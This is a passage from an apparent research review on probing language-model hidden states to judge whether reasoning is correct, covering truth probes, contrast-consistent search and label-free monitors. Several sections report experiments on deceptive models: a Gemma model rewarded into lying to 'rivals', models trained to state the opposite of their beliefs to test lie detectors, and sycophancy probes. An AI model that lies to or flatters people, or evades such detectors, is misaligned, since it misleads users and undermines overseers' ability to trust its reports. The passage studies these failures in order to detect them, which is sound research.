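A reading near chance after four tokens may also mean that the outcome is not yet determined. Bulut tested this elsewhere with rollouts, which are continuations sampled from a partial trace. At 148 points, one to three of the first four rollouts reached the right answer. Bulut then ran four more from each point, and at 55 of the 148, three to five of the eight rollouts succeeded. Rollouts from the same point share every hidden state up to that point, so any probe there gives them the same score, and even a better probe could not separate those that will succeed from those that will fail.

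### Adding early signals to a difficulty baseline

Bulut's other test used single traces and a question-only baseline. It covered 89 MATH problems and two small open models, Google's Gemma-4 E4B and Mistral's Ministral-3 3B. The baseline used the model's identity, the problem's official difficulty level and topic, and simple counts such as the number of characters. Bulut then added 15 statistics of the first 512 tokens, including entropy and how far the last layer's hidden state moved from one token to the next. Bulut had fixed the analysis in advance and ran it once on held-out problems.

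| Outcome to predict | Baseline | With early signals | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace ends in a right answer | 0.83 | 0.85 | +0.03 (−0.05 to +0.17) |
| New attempts usually succeed within 4,096 tokens | 0.88 | 0.78 | −0.09 (−0.21 to +0.03) |

Neither result shows a clear gain, but the test was too small to rule one out. The first row uses 33 traces, and its interval includes an improvement of 0.17. For Gemma, the baseline already ranked all 16 traces perfectly, so the early signals could not improve on it. For Ministral, the early signals raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76 on 17 traces, a difference that could easily be chance. The test also used summary statistics, so it applies more to label-free measures than to probes that use the full hidden state.

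Kirin's larger test on logic puzzles, described earlier, points to a small gain. The hidden states of the first 48 tokens added 0.053 to a baseline of token probabilities and facts about the puzzle, with an interval that just included zero. Kirin then added to the baseline the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The first 48 tokens still added 0.049, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.089. This comparison is more demanding than Bulut's because the end-of-prompt state can reflect how hard the puzzle is for this model.

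Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, and its probe picked the right one 74% of the time, which also suggests a real signal about the attempt. The result did not clearly hold on GSM8K (53%) or for a closely related model on the same logic puzzles (57%), as both intervals included chance. The related model's opening tokens contained little reasoning, so its result may reflect where Kirin read the trace more than the model itself.

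### Reading difficulty before the answer

Probes that read the hidden state at the end of the prompt can measure only the problem, yet they can accurately predict which problems a model will solve. This supports the sceptics' explanation that early readings describe the problem rather than the attempt.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested a very simple version on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the end-of-question hidden states for questions the model answered correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction:

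w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here h is the hidden state for a new question and μ is the midpoint of the two averages. The score measures how far h lies towards the "right" side.

The direction was found on trivia questions, where its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83. A classifier based on a numerical summary of the question's text did slightly better for five of the six models. On new subjects, the hidden states did better. For questions about which country a city is in, they gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for the text classifier. The hidden states therefore seem to hold information about what each model knows, which transfers better than cues in the wording of trivia questions.

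However, the trivia direction failed on grade-school word problems, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. It worked on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, so numbers alone don't explain the failure. Hidden states may encode knowing a fact differently from being able to carry out a chain of steps.

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes directly on mathematics and distinguished how hard a problem is for human students from how often the model itself succeeds. On problems from the AMC, an American school competition, the probes' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). For the model's own success rate, the correlation was only 0.40 to 0.64. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer traces on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A probe or a measure of trace length that tracks human difficulty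 may therefore become a worse guide to failure as the model improves.

Reading difficulty is useful when the decision is about the problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose among five options: two 7-billion-parameter models, and GPT-OSS-20B at each of its three reasoning settings. For each problem, they picked the option with the highest value of

estimated chance of success − β · cost

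where cost is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the user cares about it. Suppose β is 0.2, a cheap model costs 0.1 and an expensive one costs 1. On an easy problem with estimated chances of 0.90 and 0.95, the values are 0.88 and 0.75, so the cheap model gets the problem. On a hard problem with chances of 0.30 and 0.85, they are 0.28 and 0.65, so the expensive one does.

This method needs no information about an individual attempt. On MATH, it matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, it matched the best accuracy at 37% lower cost, though that test has only 30 problems. On GSM8K, where all the options did well, it selected a small maths model that scored 94.5% for $0.34, compared with 94.4% for $2.40 at the highest GPT-OSS setting.

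Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, used difficulty to predict whether a model's correct answer would survive changes to the problem, such as rewording or an added contradiction. To estimate difficulty without marked answers, they trained probes to predict from the prompt how long one reference model would reason. The resulting rule was right in 28 of 34 labelled cases, compared with 24 for a rule based on the length of the problem's text and 18 for always making the same prediction for a given model.

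The relation between difficulty and robustness was not stable. On competition problems, answers to easier problems were more robust, and the probe's AUROC was 0.88. On MATH, answers to easier problems were less robust, so the same rule scored 0.35, worse than chance. Ishraq and colleagues had also chosen the rule's direction after looking at the 34 competition cases. Anyone who uses difficulty as a stand-in for another property needs to recheck the relation on each new set of problems.

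### Why longer paths look less direct

Length can mislead in a different way, because it changes the geometry of a path even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, studied this with a measure called directness. At one layer, they recorded the hidden state every ten tokens and divided the straight-line distance from start to finish by the length of the path:

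directness = ‖h₍T₎ − h₀‖ / Σₜ ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖

A straight path has a directness of 1. A path that goes 3 units east and then 4 north ends 5 units from its start after travelling 7, so its directness is 5/7, or 0.71.

Suppose every step has length 1 and goes in a direction unrelated to the others. After N steps, the path is N units long but typically ends only about √N units from its start, because the steps partly cancel out. Directness is then about 1/√N, which is 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. The longer path therefore scores half as direct, even though the steps are equally unrelated in both.

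The same arithmetic applies to the three measures by Vilas and colleagues. If hidden states move randomly between n segments, Net Change and Aligned Change both shrink roughly as 1/√n, while Cumulative Change grows with n. If correct traces are shorter, they will score higher on the first two and lower on the third, which is the pattern Vilas and colleagues found. Real hidden states do not move at random, so this doesn't prove that length explains the results, but researchers would need to compare traces of equal length before attributing the results to the quality of the reasoning.

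Gjølbye and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). They estimated each problem's difficulty from the results of 32 models. Before any correction, harder problems had less direct paths. For the reasoning models, the median rank correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 on programming problems.

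To remove the effect of length, they fitted a line for each model and layer that predicts a problem's average directness from the logarithm of its average trace length:

directness = a + b · log(length) + remainder

They then correlated the remainder with difficulty. A positive correlation means that paths on harder problems are more direct than expected for their length.

| Task | Reasoning models, corrected | Ordinary models, corrected |
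|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Gjølbye and colleagues describe this as a reversal in all three tasks. The description fits programming and satisfiability better than mathematics, where the corrected values are close to zero. Only programming shows a large difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones.

The corrected values also depend on how one removes the effect of length. Using 1/√length instead of the logarithm of length gave nearly the same ordering of results (correlation 0.96), which is reassuring because random movement would produce exactly that relation. But taking the logarithm of directness as well gave an unrelated ordering, and comparing problems within groups of similar length gave a partly reversed one (correlation −0.62). The gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming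 appeared under all four methods, although its size varied. The safest conclusion is that uncorrected directness is misleading. It is less certain what the corrected version measures, and Gjølbye and colleagues caution that it is not a direct measure of reasoning quality.

### When length is part of the signal

Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty but not for length, which can vary between attempts and may therefore carry information about them. In two of Bulut's three exceptional problems, the early signal came from attempts where the model skipped the reasoning and gave a short, wrong answer. A monitor would be right to flag those attempts, although a token count would also flag them once they were finished.

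Kirin's within-problem result has a similar explanation. In 78% of 237 pairs of answers to the same puzzle, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion sooner than the correct one. The probe picked the correct answer in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the rest. It seems to have mainly detected that the model was about to commit to an answer too soon. The probe read 48 tokens of every trace, so it could not have been counting tokens and was predicting something about how the attempt would continue.

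A token limit can make an answer's length look like a sign of its correctness. When Kirin stopped GSM8K answers after 224 tokens, 60.6% counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that Kirin's program could read were correct. Many of the earlier "errors" were therefore answers that had been cut off, and a probe trained on such labels partly learns to predict which answers will be long. David's limit was 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so some of David's labels may have the same fault.

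Bulut found that token limits can also make it look as if a model had a crucial insight partway through a trace. Rollouts from a later point have less work left to fit within the limit, so they may mostly succeed where rollouts from an earlier point mostly fail, even without an insight in between. Bulut tested two models on 89 problems, comparing the later rollouts with new attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of the 178 model-problem pairs showed an advantage for the partial trace that met Bulut's criteria and that a longer new attempt could not match. An internal signal that jumps at such a point may therefore reflect only how much work remains.

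### Which results have faced these tests

Few of the positive results have faced both a within-problem comparison and a strong difficulty baseline.

| Result | Right and wrong attempts at the same problem | Difficulty baseline |
|---|---|---|
| David, first four tokens | No, one trace per problem | Easy and hard problems scored separately |
| Bulut's reconstruction of it | Yes, at chance on average | Yes, 0.981 from other attempts |
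| Kirin, first 48 tokens | Yes, 74% on logic puzzles, unclear elsewhere | Yes, a gain of about 0.05 |
| Orgad and colleagues, finished short answers | Yes, choosing among 30 answers | Unnecessary for that choice |
| *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, late steps | No | No, but tested on traces of similar length |
| Zhang and colleagues, intermediate answers | No | No |

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares attempts at the same problem for its probes on complete traces, but not for its probe on the first step. Furuya and Tanimura did not hold difficulty fixed in their length check on StALT.

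The largest gap is in readings at intermediate answers, where Zhang and colleagues reported some of the best results. Bulut predicts that adding a question-only baseline and a within-problem comparison would shrink those results substantially. The early-stopping experiment does not settle whether it would. With a score that depended only on difficulty, the model would stop at its first answer on easy problems and continue on hard ones. That alone could beat the rule Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, which stopped the model after the same number of answers on every problem.

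There is also reason to expect that part of the signal would survive. An intermediate answer is already right or wrong, whereas after four tokens the model has hardly begun. Orgad and colleagues' probe could choose well among finished answers to the same question. Sun and colleagues could often decode the correct digit of a sum when the model was about to write a wrong one, and an estimate of difficulty would not reveal that digit.

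Zhang and colleagues' traces often contain both right and wrong answers to the same problem, so the data for a direct test may already exist. That test would also need to match answers by their position in the trace. If a model tends to correct itself, its later answers will be right more often, and a probe could score well by detecting how many attempts came before.

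## Can correctness be identified without ground truth?

Researchers can compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem only after someone has marked them. Methods that don't need these labels would be most valuable when nobody can mark the attempts, for example when a model works on problems its users cannot solve. But hidden states can fall into two distinct groups for reasons unrelated to correctness. Even if the groups do correspond to right and wrong answers, a researcher without labels cannot tell which is which.

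Suppose a score divides 100 answers into groups of 60 and 40. The groups might be right and wrong answers, long and short answers, or answers to algebra and geometry questions. If they are right and wrong answers, the model's accuracy is either 60% or 40%, depending on which group is right.

Most research on this problem concerns short statements rather than long reasoning traces. It still applies to reasoning, because a trace ends in a statement, such as "the answer is 42".

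### Logic in place of labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. A feature that represents truth has to treat the two as opposites, and Burns and colleagues expected few other features to do this. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then takes the model's hidden state at the last token of each text.

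The most obvious difference between the two hidden states comes from the final word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each hidden state into a probability that the text is true. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = min{p(yes), p(no)}²

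The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss pushes the lower probability towards zero. These are the losses for some possible outputs on one question:

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
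| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. A trained probe may therefore separate true statements from false ones perfectly, yet get every answer wrong. Burns and colleagues computed accuracy both ways and kept the higher figure. Choosing the higher figure requires the labels, and it ensures that a CCS probe never scores below 50%.

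They also describe a way to find the sign without labels, at least in principle. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so "both are true" must be false. Whichever group contains that compound statement is the false one. This works only if the groups reflect truth and the model represents the truth of compound statements.

Over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Picking the answer the model gave the higher probability, after correcting for its bias towards one answer, was right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. CCS probes also transferred well. One trained on product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, which suggests that it did not rely only on features peculiar to the reviews.

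Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with a list of wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to find the truth even when the model's output was false. However, a list of correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the wrong answers may have confused UnifiedQA rather than led it to imitate them.

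### Other features pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h:

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

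confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The loss is as low as it can be, whatever the property. A second theorem extends this to probes that give intermediate probabilities. Replacing each probability p with 1 − p on any subset of the questions leaves a symmetrical version of the loss unchanged. With n questions, all 2ⁿ ways of answering them therefore have the same symmetrical loss.

The theorems don't show that a linear probe can express all these answers, or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the most prominent feature could still be truth. They therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind.

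One experiment added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS was meant to detect whether each review was positive, but its accuracy fell to 50%. In many runs, it perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". These runs differed from the rest only in the probe's random starting values.

This is surprising because both texts in a pair end with the same added word. A feature that depended only on that word would take the same value in both and fail the consistency test. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that such a feature can give rise to other features that do differ within a pair. One example would be a feature that responds to particular combinations of the added word and the proposed answer.

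A more realistic version of the experiment added the opinion of a character, Alice, to each prompt. The probes then predicted whether Alice thought the review was positive, rather than whether it was positive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may be detecting only whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the proposed answer, rather than representing her belief.

They then removed the explicit opinion. The new prompt described Alice as giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and included some examples. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but remained fairly accurate on other topics. Two other label-free methods mostly gave the right answers, so this result is less general than the others.

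The wording of ordinary prompts mattered too. On questions that exploit common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally. Without labels, there would be no principled way to choose the better prompt.

### Coherence, truth and belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that CCS probes can fail even when no irrelevant words are added to the text. They trained the probes on simple statements and their negations, using a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50 to 57%. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", and its average output at the last layer was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one.

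Subtracting each group's average should have prevented this, but the probes in these results were small neural networks, which can still use differences in how the two groups spread around their averages. A linear probe would be much less able to do this. But Levinstein and Herrmann tried several versions of the method, and none did meaningfully better than chance.

They also argue that stricter logical tests would not solve the problem. Let A be "this statement is true and commonly believed". The probabilities of A and its negation add up to 1, as they do for any proposition. A probe for A would therefore pass the consistency test, even though it would reject true statements that few people believe. Requiring the outputs to obey every law of probability would rule out some false candidates, but many would remain.

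CCS outputs are not degrees of belief either. If a model were 60% sure of a statement, the probe would ideally output the values in the third row of the table above, but the loss is lower when it outputs 0.99 and 0.01.

Even an accurate probe might not be reading what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle but are the opposite of what he believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria that a belief-like representation should meet: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot establish.

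Even a perfect belief reader would not be enough to judge reasoning. A model that made an honest mistake would believe its wrong answer, so the reader would label that answer true.

### Replies and repairs

Burns replied to part of this criticism in advance, in a 2022 essay that Farquhar and colleagues discuss. Burns accepts that some other features will behave like truth but argues that there may be few enough to examine one by one, in which case the method would still be very useful. With eight candidates, three well-chosen questions with known answers could be enough to pick out the right one.

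Farquhar and colleagues expect many more candidates. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Neither side has counted the candidates in a real model.

Both sides also cite a result from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. When applied to the differences within pairs, it does almost as well as CCS (70.1% against 71.2%), although it ignores the consistency rule. Burns and colleagues conclude that truth is a prominent feature in these models, while Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS finds whatever is most prominent and that the consistency rule contributes little. Both conclusions fit the ordinary datasets, but only the second explains the results with "Banana" and Alice.

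*Cluster-norm* tries to remove such distractions by grouping the hidden states into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. This can remove a prominent distraction that splits the data into clusters, but it gives no new reason to think that the remaining feature is truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) replaces the two-way choice with a classifier that has more than two classes. It combines this classifier with conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to control how often a classifier's stated range of answers misses the right one. This should make the classifier more cautious about doubtful statements, but the method needs ground truth.

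### The sign problem in reasoning models

Anyone using a formula to score reasoning traces also has to choose its sign, that is, whether a high value means a right answer, and that choice may not carry over to another model. One example is CoE-R, the Chain-of-Embedding score that Wang and colleagues compute from a response's path through the layers. Furuya and Tanimura tested it on seven models. The table gives its AUROC, along with that of a simpler measure, the average distance between the hidden states of neighbouring tokens.

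| Model | CoE-R, MATH-500 | CoE-R, GSM8K | Average movement, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

On MATH-500, CoE-R has an AUROC of 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. Reversing the score gives 0.71, so it is about as informative for Qwen3-8B as for SmolLM3-3B. But choosing the trace with the higher score works for SmolLM3-3B and would usually pick the wrong trace for Qwen3-8B. Both are reasoning models, so knowing the model type would not have been enough to determine whether to reverse the score. The direction of average movement is more consistent among the reasoning models but reverses for the last two, which are ordinary models.

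Even familiar scores can be reported with the wrong sign. Furuya and Tanimura state that they reversed perplexity and entropy, since both rise with uncertainty. Yet for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K they report an AUROC of 0.74 for entropy and 0.26 for perplexity, and the two values also sum to about 1 for the other Qwen3 models. They probably left perplexity unreversed by mistake.

A few labels are usually enough to find the sign. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the uncertainty of an AUROC implies that 20 right and 20 wrong traces would give the correct sign more than 99% of the time if the true AUROC were 0.71. The traces would have to come from the same model and the same kind of problem.

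One could also use imperfect labels, such as whether an answer agrees with most of the model's other attempts. Suppose a share a of the traces labelled right really are right, and a share b of those labelled wrong really are wrong. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the score, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) · (a + b − 1)

With a = 0.9, b = 0.7 and a true AUROC of 0.71, the measured AUROC is 0.63. The signal looks weaker but keeps its direction. But the condition about errors is hard to meet. When a model repeatedly makes the same mistake, labels based on agreement mark it as right, and the model's hidden states may also resemble those of a right answer. The score could then appear to measure correctness when it only measures how consistently the model gives the same answer.

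### Borrowing labels from another task

If correctness looked the same in hidden states on every task, researchers could train a probe on problems with known answers and use it on problems without them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, make the case that something like this is possible. (A hyperplane is the flat boundary that a linear probe draws between two classes.)

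A probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on new questions from that set but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on those eight. A probe trained on more than 40 datasets reached about 70% on kinds of task it had not seen, such as summarisation, which was 14 points better than a probe trained on a single dataset. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each, since about ten per dataset were enough.

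An accuracy of 70% is well above the 50% expected by chance, but too low to replace an answer key. The wrong answers also came from outside the model. For many datasets, GPT-4-turbo wrote convincing wrong answers, so part of the signal could be a difference in style between its answers and the genuine ones.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, instead used the models' own answers. They trained linear probes on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and maths, with three models of up to 8 billion parameters. Probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two sets of trivia questions, but for most other pairs of tasks they did much worse than a probe trained on the target task.

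To find out why, they measured the cosine similarity between the probes' directions. It was below 0.5 for most pairs but above 0.7 for the two trivia sets. Pairs with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. They also trained sparse probes, which use only a few of the hidden state's 3,584 entries. For most pairs of tasks, the entries used overlapped by less than 15%.

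"Orthogonal" is too strong for these results. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would be a substantial resemblance. A correlation of 0.59 also leaves about 65% of the variation in transfer unexplained. The low overlap between sparse probes is even weaker evidence, because a sparse probe may pick any of several entries that carry the same information.

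The best evidence that the signals are task-specific comes from combining tasks. A probe trained on six of the seven datasets did substantially worse on the remaining one than a probe trained on it directly. The best weighted sum of six probes, each trained on one of the other datasets, also did substantially worse, even though Azizian and colleagues used labels from the seventh dataset to choose the weights. But a single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the specialised ones, so one direction can work for many tasks if the training labels cover all of them.

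This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result. A varied training set helps a probe find what the tasks have in common, which seems to be enough for moderate accuracy on a new task, while much of the remaining signal is specific to each task. It also fits the uneven transfer that Zhang and colleagues found between maths and logic puzzles. Labels from other tasks are a reasonable starting point, but the only way to know how well they work on a new task is to mark some of its answers.

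### When truth has an alias

Training labels can't distinguish truth from another property that matches it across the training examples. Levinstein and Herrmann's supervised probes were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37 to 41% accurate on negated statements of the same kind. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to only 53 to 60%. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

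Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studies the extreme case, in which two properties agree on every training example. A model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its prompt. It should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival:

| Secret bit | Prescribed answer to an ally | Prescribed answer to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

With an ally, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained only on conversations with allies therefore cannot distinguish them, however many examples it has. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so for any such probe

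AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu rewarded a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for playing this game until it lied to rivals every time. In the last layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A new probe trained on both kinds of conversation decoded the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low AUROC does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

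The new probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two properties may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may simply have read a stored copy of it. The experiment does show that a score below chance is not evidence that the truth has disappeared from the hidden states.

Aliasing doesn't always produce a reversed score. Two models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and the ally-trained probe still identified the truth fairly well in both (0.82 and 0.97). Someone who saw only the ally conversations could not have predicted which outcome would occur.

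Retraining a probe for each new condition can also mislead. Jayabahu compared 14 versions of instructions telling a Llama model to deceive rivals. A single probe, trained once and left unchanged, had AUROCs for the truth between 0.875 and 1.000 across the versions. Probes retrained for each version ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which alone would suggest that some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth. On the version with the largest gap, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect with allies.

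In reasoning traces, correctness can plausibly coincide with other properties. In Zhang and colleagues' early-stopping experiment, most of the model's final answers were right, so the right answer was usually also the one the model would settle on. A probe trained on such data might learn to detect either property. Testing it on wrong final answers, and on right answers that the model later abandons, could show which one it learned.

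The remedy is to include such cases in the probe's training data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) did this for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the model agreed with a user who was right. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify these examples as sycophantic. This remedy works only for aliases that researchers have thought of.

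Detectors that work on one kind of falsehood can also fail on another. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on models instructed to lie and on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. The two activation probes and a classifier based on token probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. The fourth detector, a judge that read the models' reasoning, stayed at 82% accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers. But Cooney had used the written reasoning to verify what the models believed, which favoured that judge.

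### Consistent with a mistake

In long traces, a probe meant to detect correctness is especially likely to detect coherence with the preceding text instead. If a model writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and then adds 6 to get 60, the second step follows correctly from the first but takes the model no closer to the right answer. In traces without mistakes, steps that are coherent with the preceding text are usually right, so a probe trained on those traces could learn to detect coherence.

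Kim, In and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PAIR* with records of AI agents that use tools over several turns. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite one earlier turn to contain a plausible mistake, such as misreading a tool's output. The last turn was unchanged, so any change in a probe's performance on it had to come from the context. Probes trained on clean records, using the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, became much less accurate when the context contained a mistake. A probe using attention statistics, such as the share of attention going to earlier turns, lost less accuracy but performed worse on clean records.

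A further test separated coherence from correctness by comparing turns that fitted the context but were wrong with "repair" turns that took the right action despite contradicting an earlier mistake. All three hidden-state probes scored at or below chance, while the attention probe scored well above it.

The paper describes this comparison in two conflicting ways, and how much the result shows depends on which is right. In the main text, wrong turns and repairs both follow a context with a mistake. In the appendix, only the repairs do, and the wrong turns follow a clean context. If the appendix is right, a probe that gave lower scores to everything after a mistake would also fail, even if it ignored how well the turn itself fitted. The matched records avoid this ambiguity, but they show only that flawed contexts harm the probes' performance, not that the probes measure coherence.

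Kim and colleagues combine the two signals. A hidden-state probe gives a first score, and a second classifier adjusts it using the attention statistics. On ToolBench, one of their two benchmarks, the combination had an AUROC of 0.81 for single turns, compared with 0.77 for the basic hidden-state probe and 0.60 for the label-free CoE-C. The second classifier needed labelled examples of flawed contexts to learn this adjustment.

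Label-free measures of traces may have the same weakness. Vilas and colleagues use Aligned Change to measure how directly hidden states move towards their end point. It could be high when a model makes an early mistake and continues steadily from it to the wrong answer, and lower when the model backtracks to correct the mistake.

### Uses that need no answer key, and uses that do

Researchers can test a measure of effort without knowing any answers, by changing how much work the model has to do. Furuya and Tanimura did this for StALT, their measure of movement between tokens, by putting part of a solution in the prompt. Their results were mixed, but the design is sound.

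Detecting unusual traces doesn't require ground truth either. A monitor can flag a trace whose hidden states differ greatly from those of other traces and pass it to a person or a stronger model, without determining whether the trace is unusually bad or unusually good. An unusual trace may be the only correct one on a problem that the model nearly always gets wrong.

Ranking traces from best to worst requires at least enough labeled examples to determine whether high scores indicate good or bad traces, and ideally enough to compare attempts at the same problem. Converting the ranking into calibrated probabilities requires even more.

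Researchers who claim that a score measures correctness need to test it on labeled traces that separate correctness from other properties the score might track. These include wrong answers that are short, confident or consistent with everything before them, and right answers that follow a correction. Researchers can also add something irrelevant but prominent to the prompt, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and check whether the score tracks it.

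Even these tests are unavailable on problems that nobody can mark, so researchers have to assume that a relation found on easier problems still holds on harder ones. Software tests and proof checkers can help in programming and mathematics, where checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Elsewhere, as Farquhar and colleagues note, label-free methods have to identify the right feature, and supervised methods need accurate labels for questions that people cannot answer. Farquhar and colleagues leave open which problem is harder to solve.

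## Can internal signals say where and why reasoning fails?

What a user should do about an answer that is probably wrong depends on where and why the reasoning failed. If the problem is beyond the model, the user needs a stronger one. If the model solves such problems half the time, another attempt may be enough. If a single step ruined an otherwise sound trace, the model could resume from just before that step, provided the step can be located. To stop the error from recurring, a developer also has to know which part of the model's computation caused it.

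A probe with a high AUROC for correctness can detect wrong answers, but it may not be able to identify the kind of failure, the step where it occurred or its cause. Identifying each of these requires separate labels and a separate test.

### Three kinds of failure

Subhnil and colleagues used rollouts to create such labels. They took 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard maths problems, and split them into steps of at least 400 tokens. For each incorrect trace, they sampled 8 or 16 continuations from the start and from about every second step, and recorded the share from each point that reached the right answer.

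A low share at one point may just be bad luck, so they judge each point by the highest share there or anywhere later in the trace:

best[t] = max(share[t], share[t+1], …, share[T])

The trace counts as unrecoverable from the first point where this value is 0.1 or less. The invented example below has eight continuations from each point, and its trace becomes unrecoverable at step 6.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
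|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful continuations | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Share | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Best share from here on | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

All eight continuations from step 2 failed, but three succeeded from step 4, so the trace was still recoverable at step 2.

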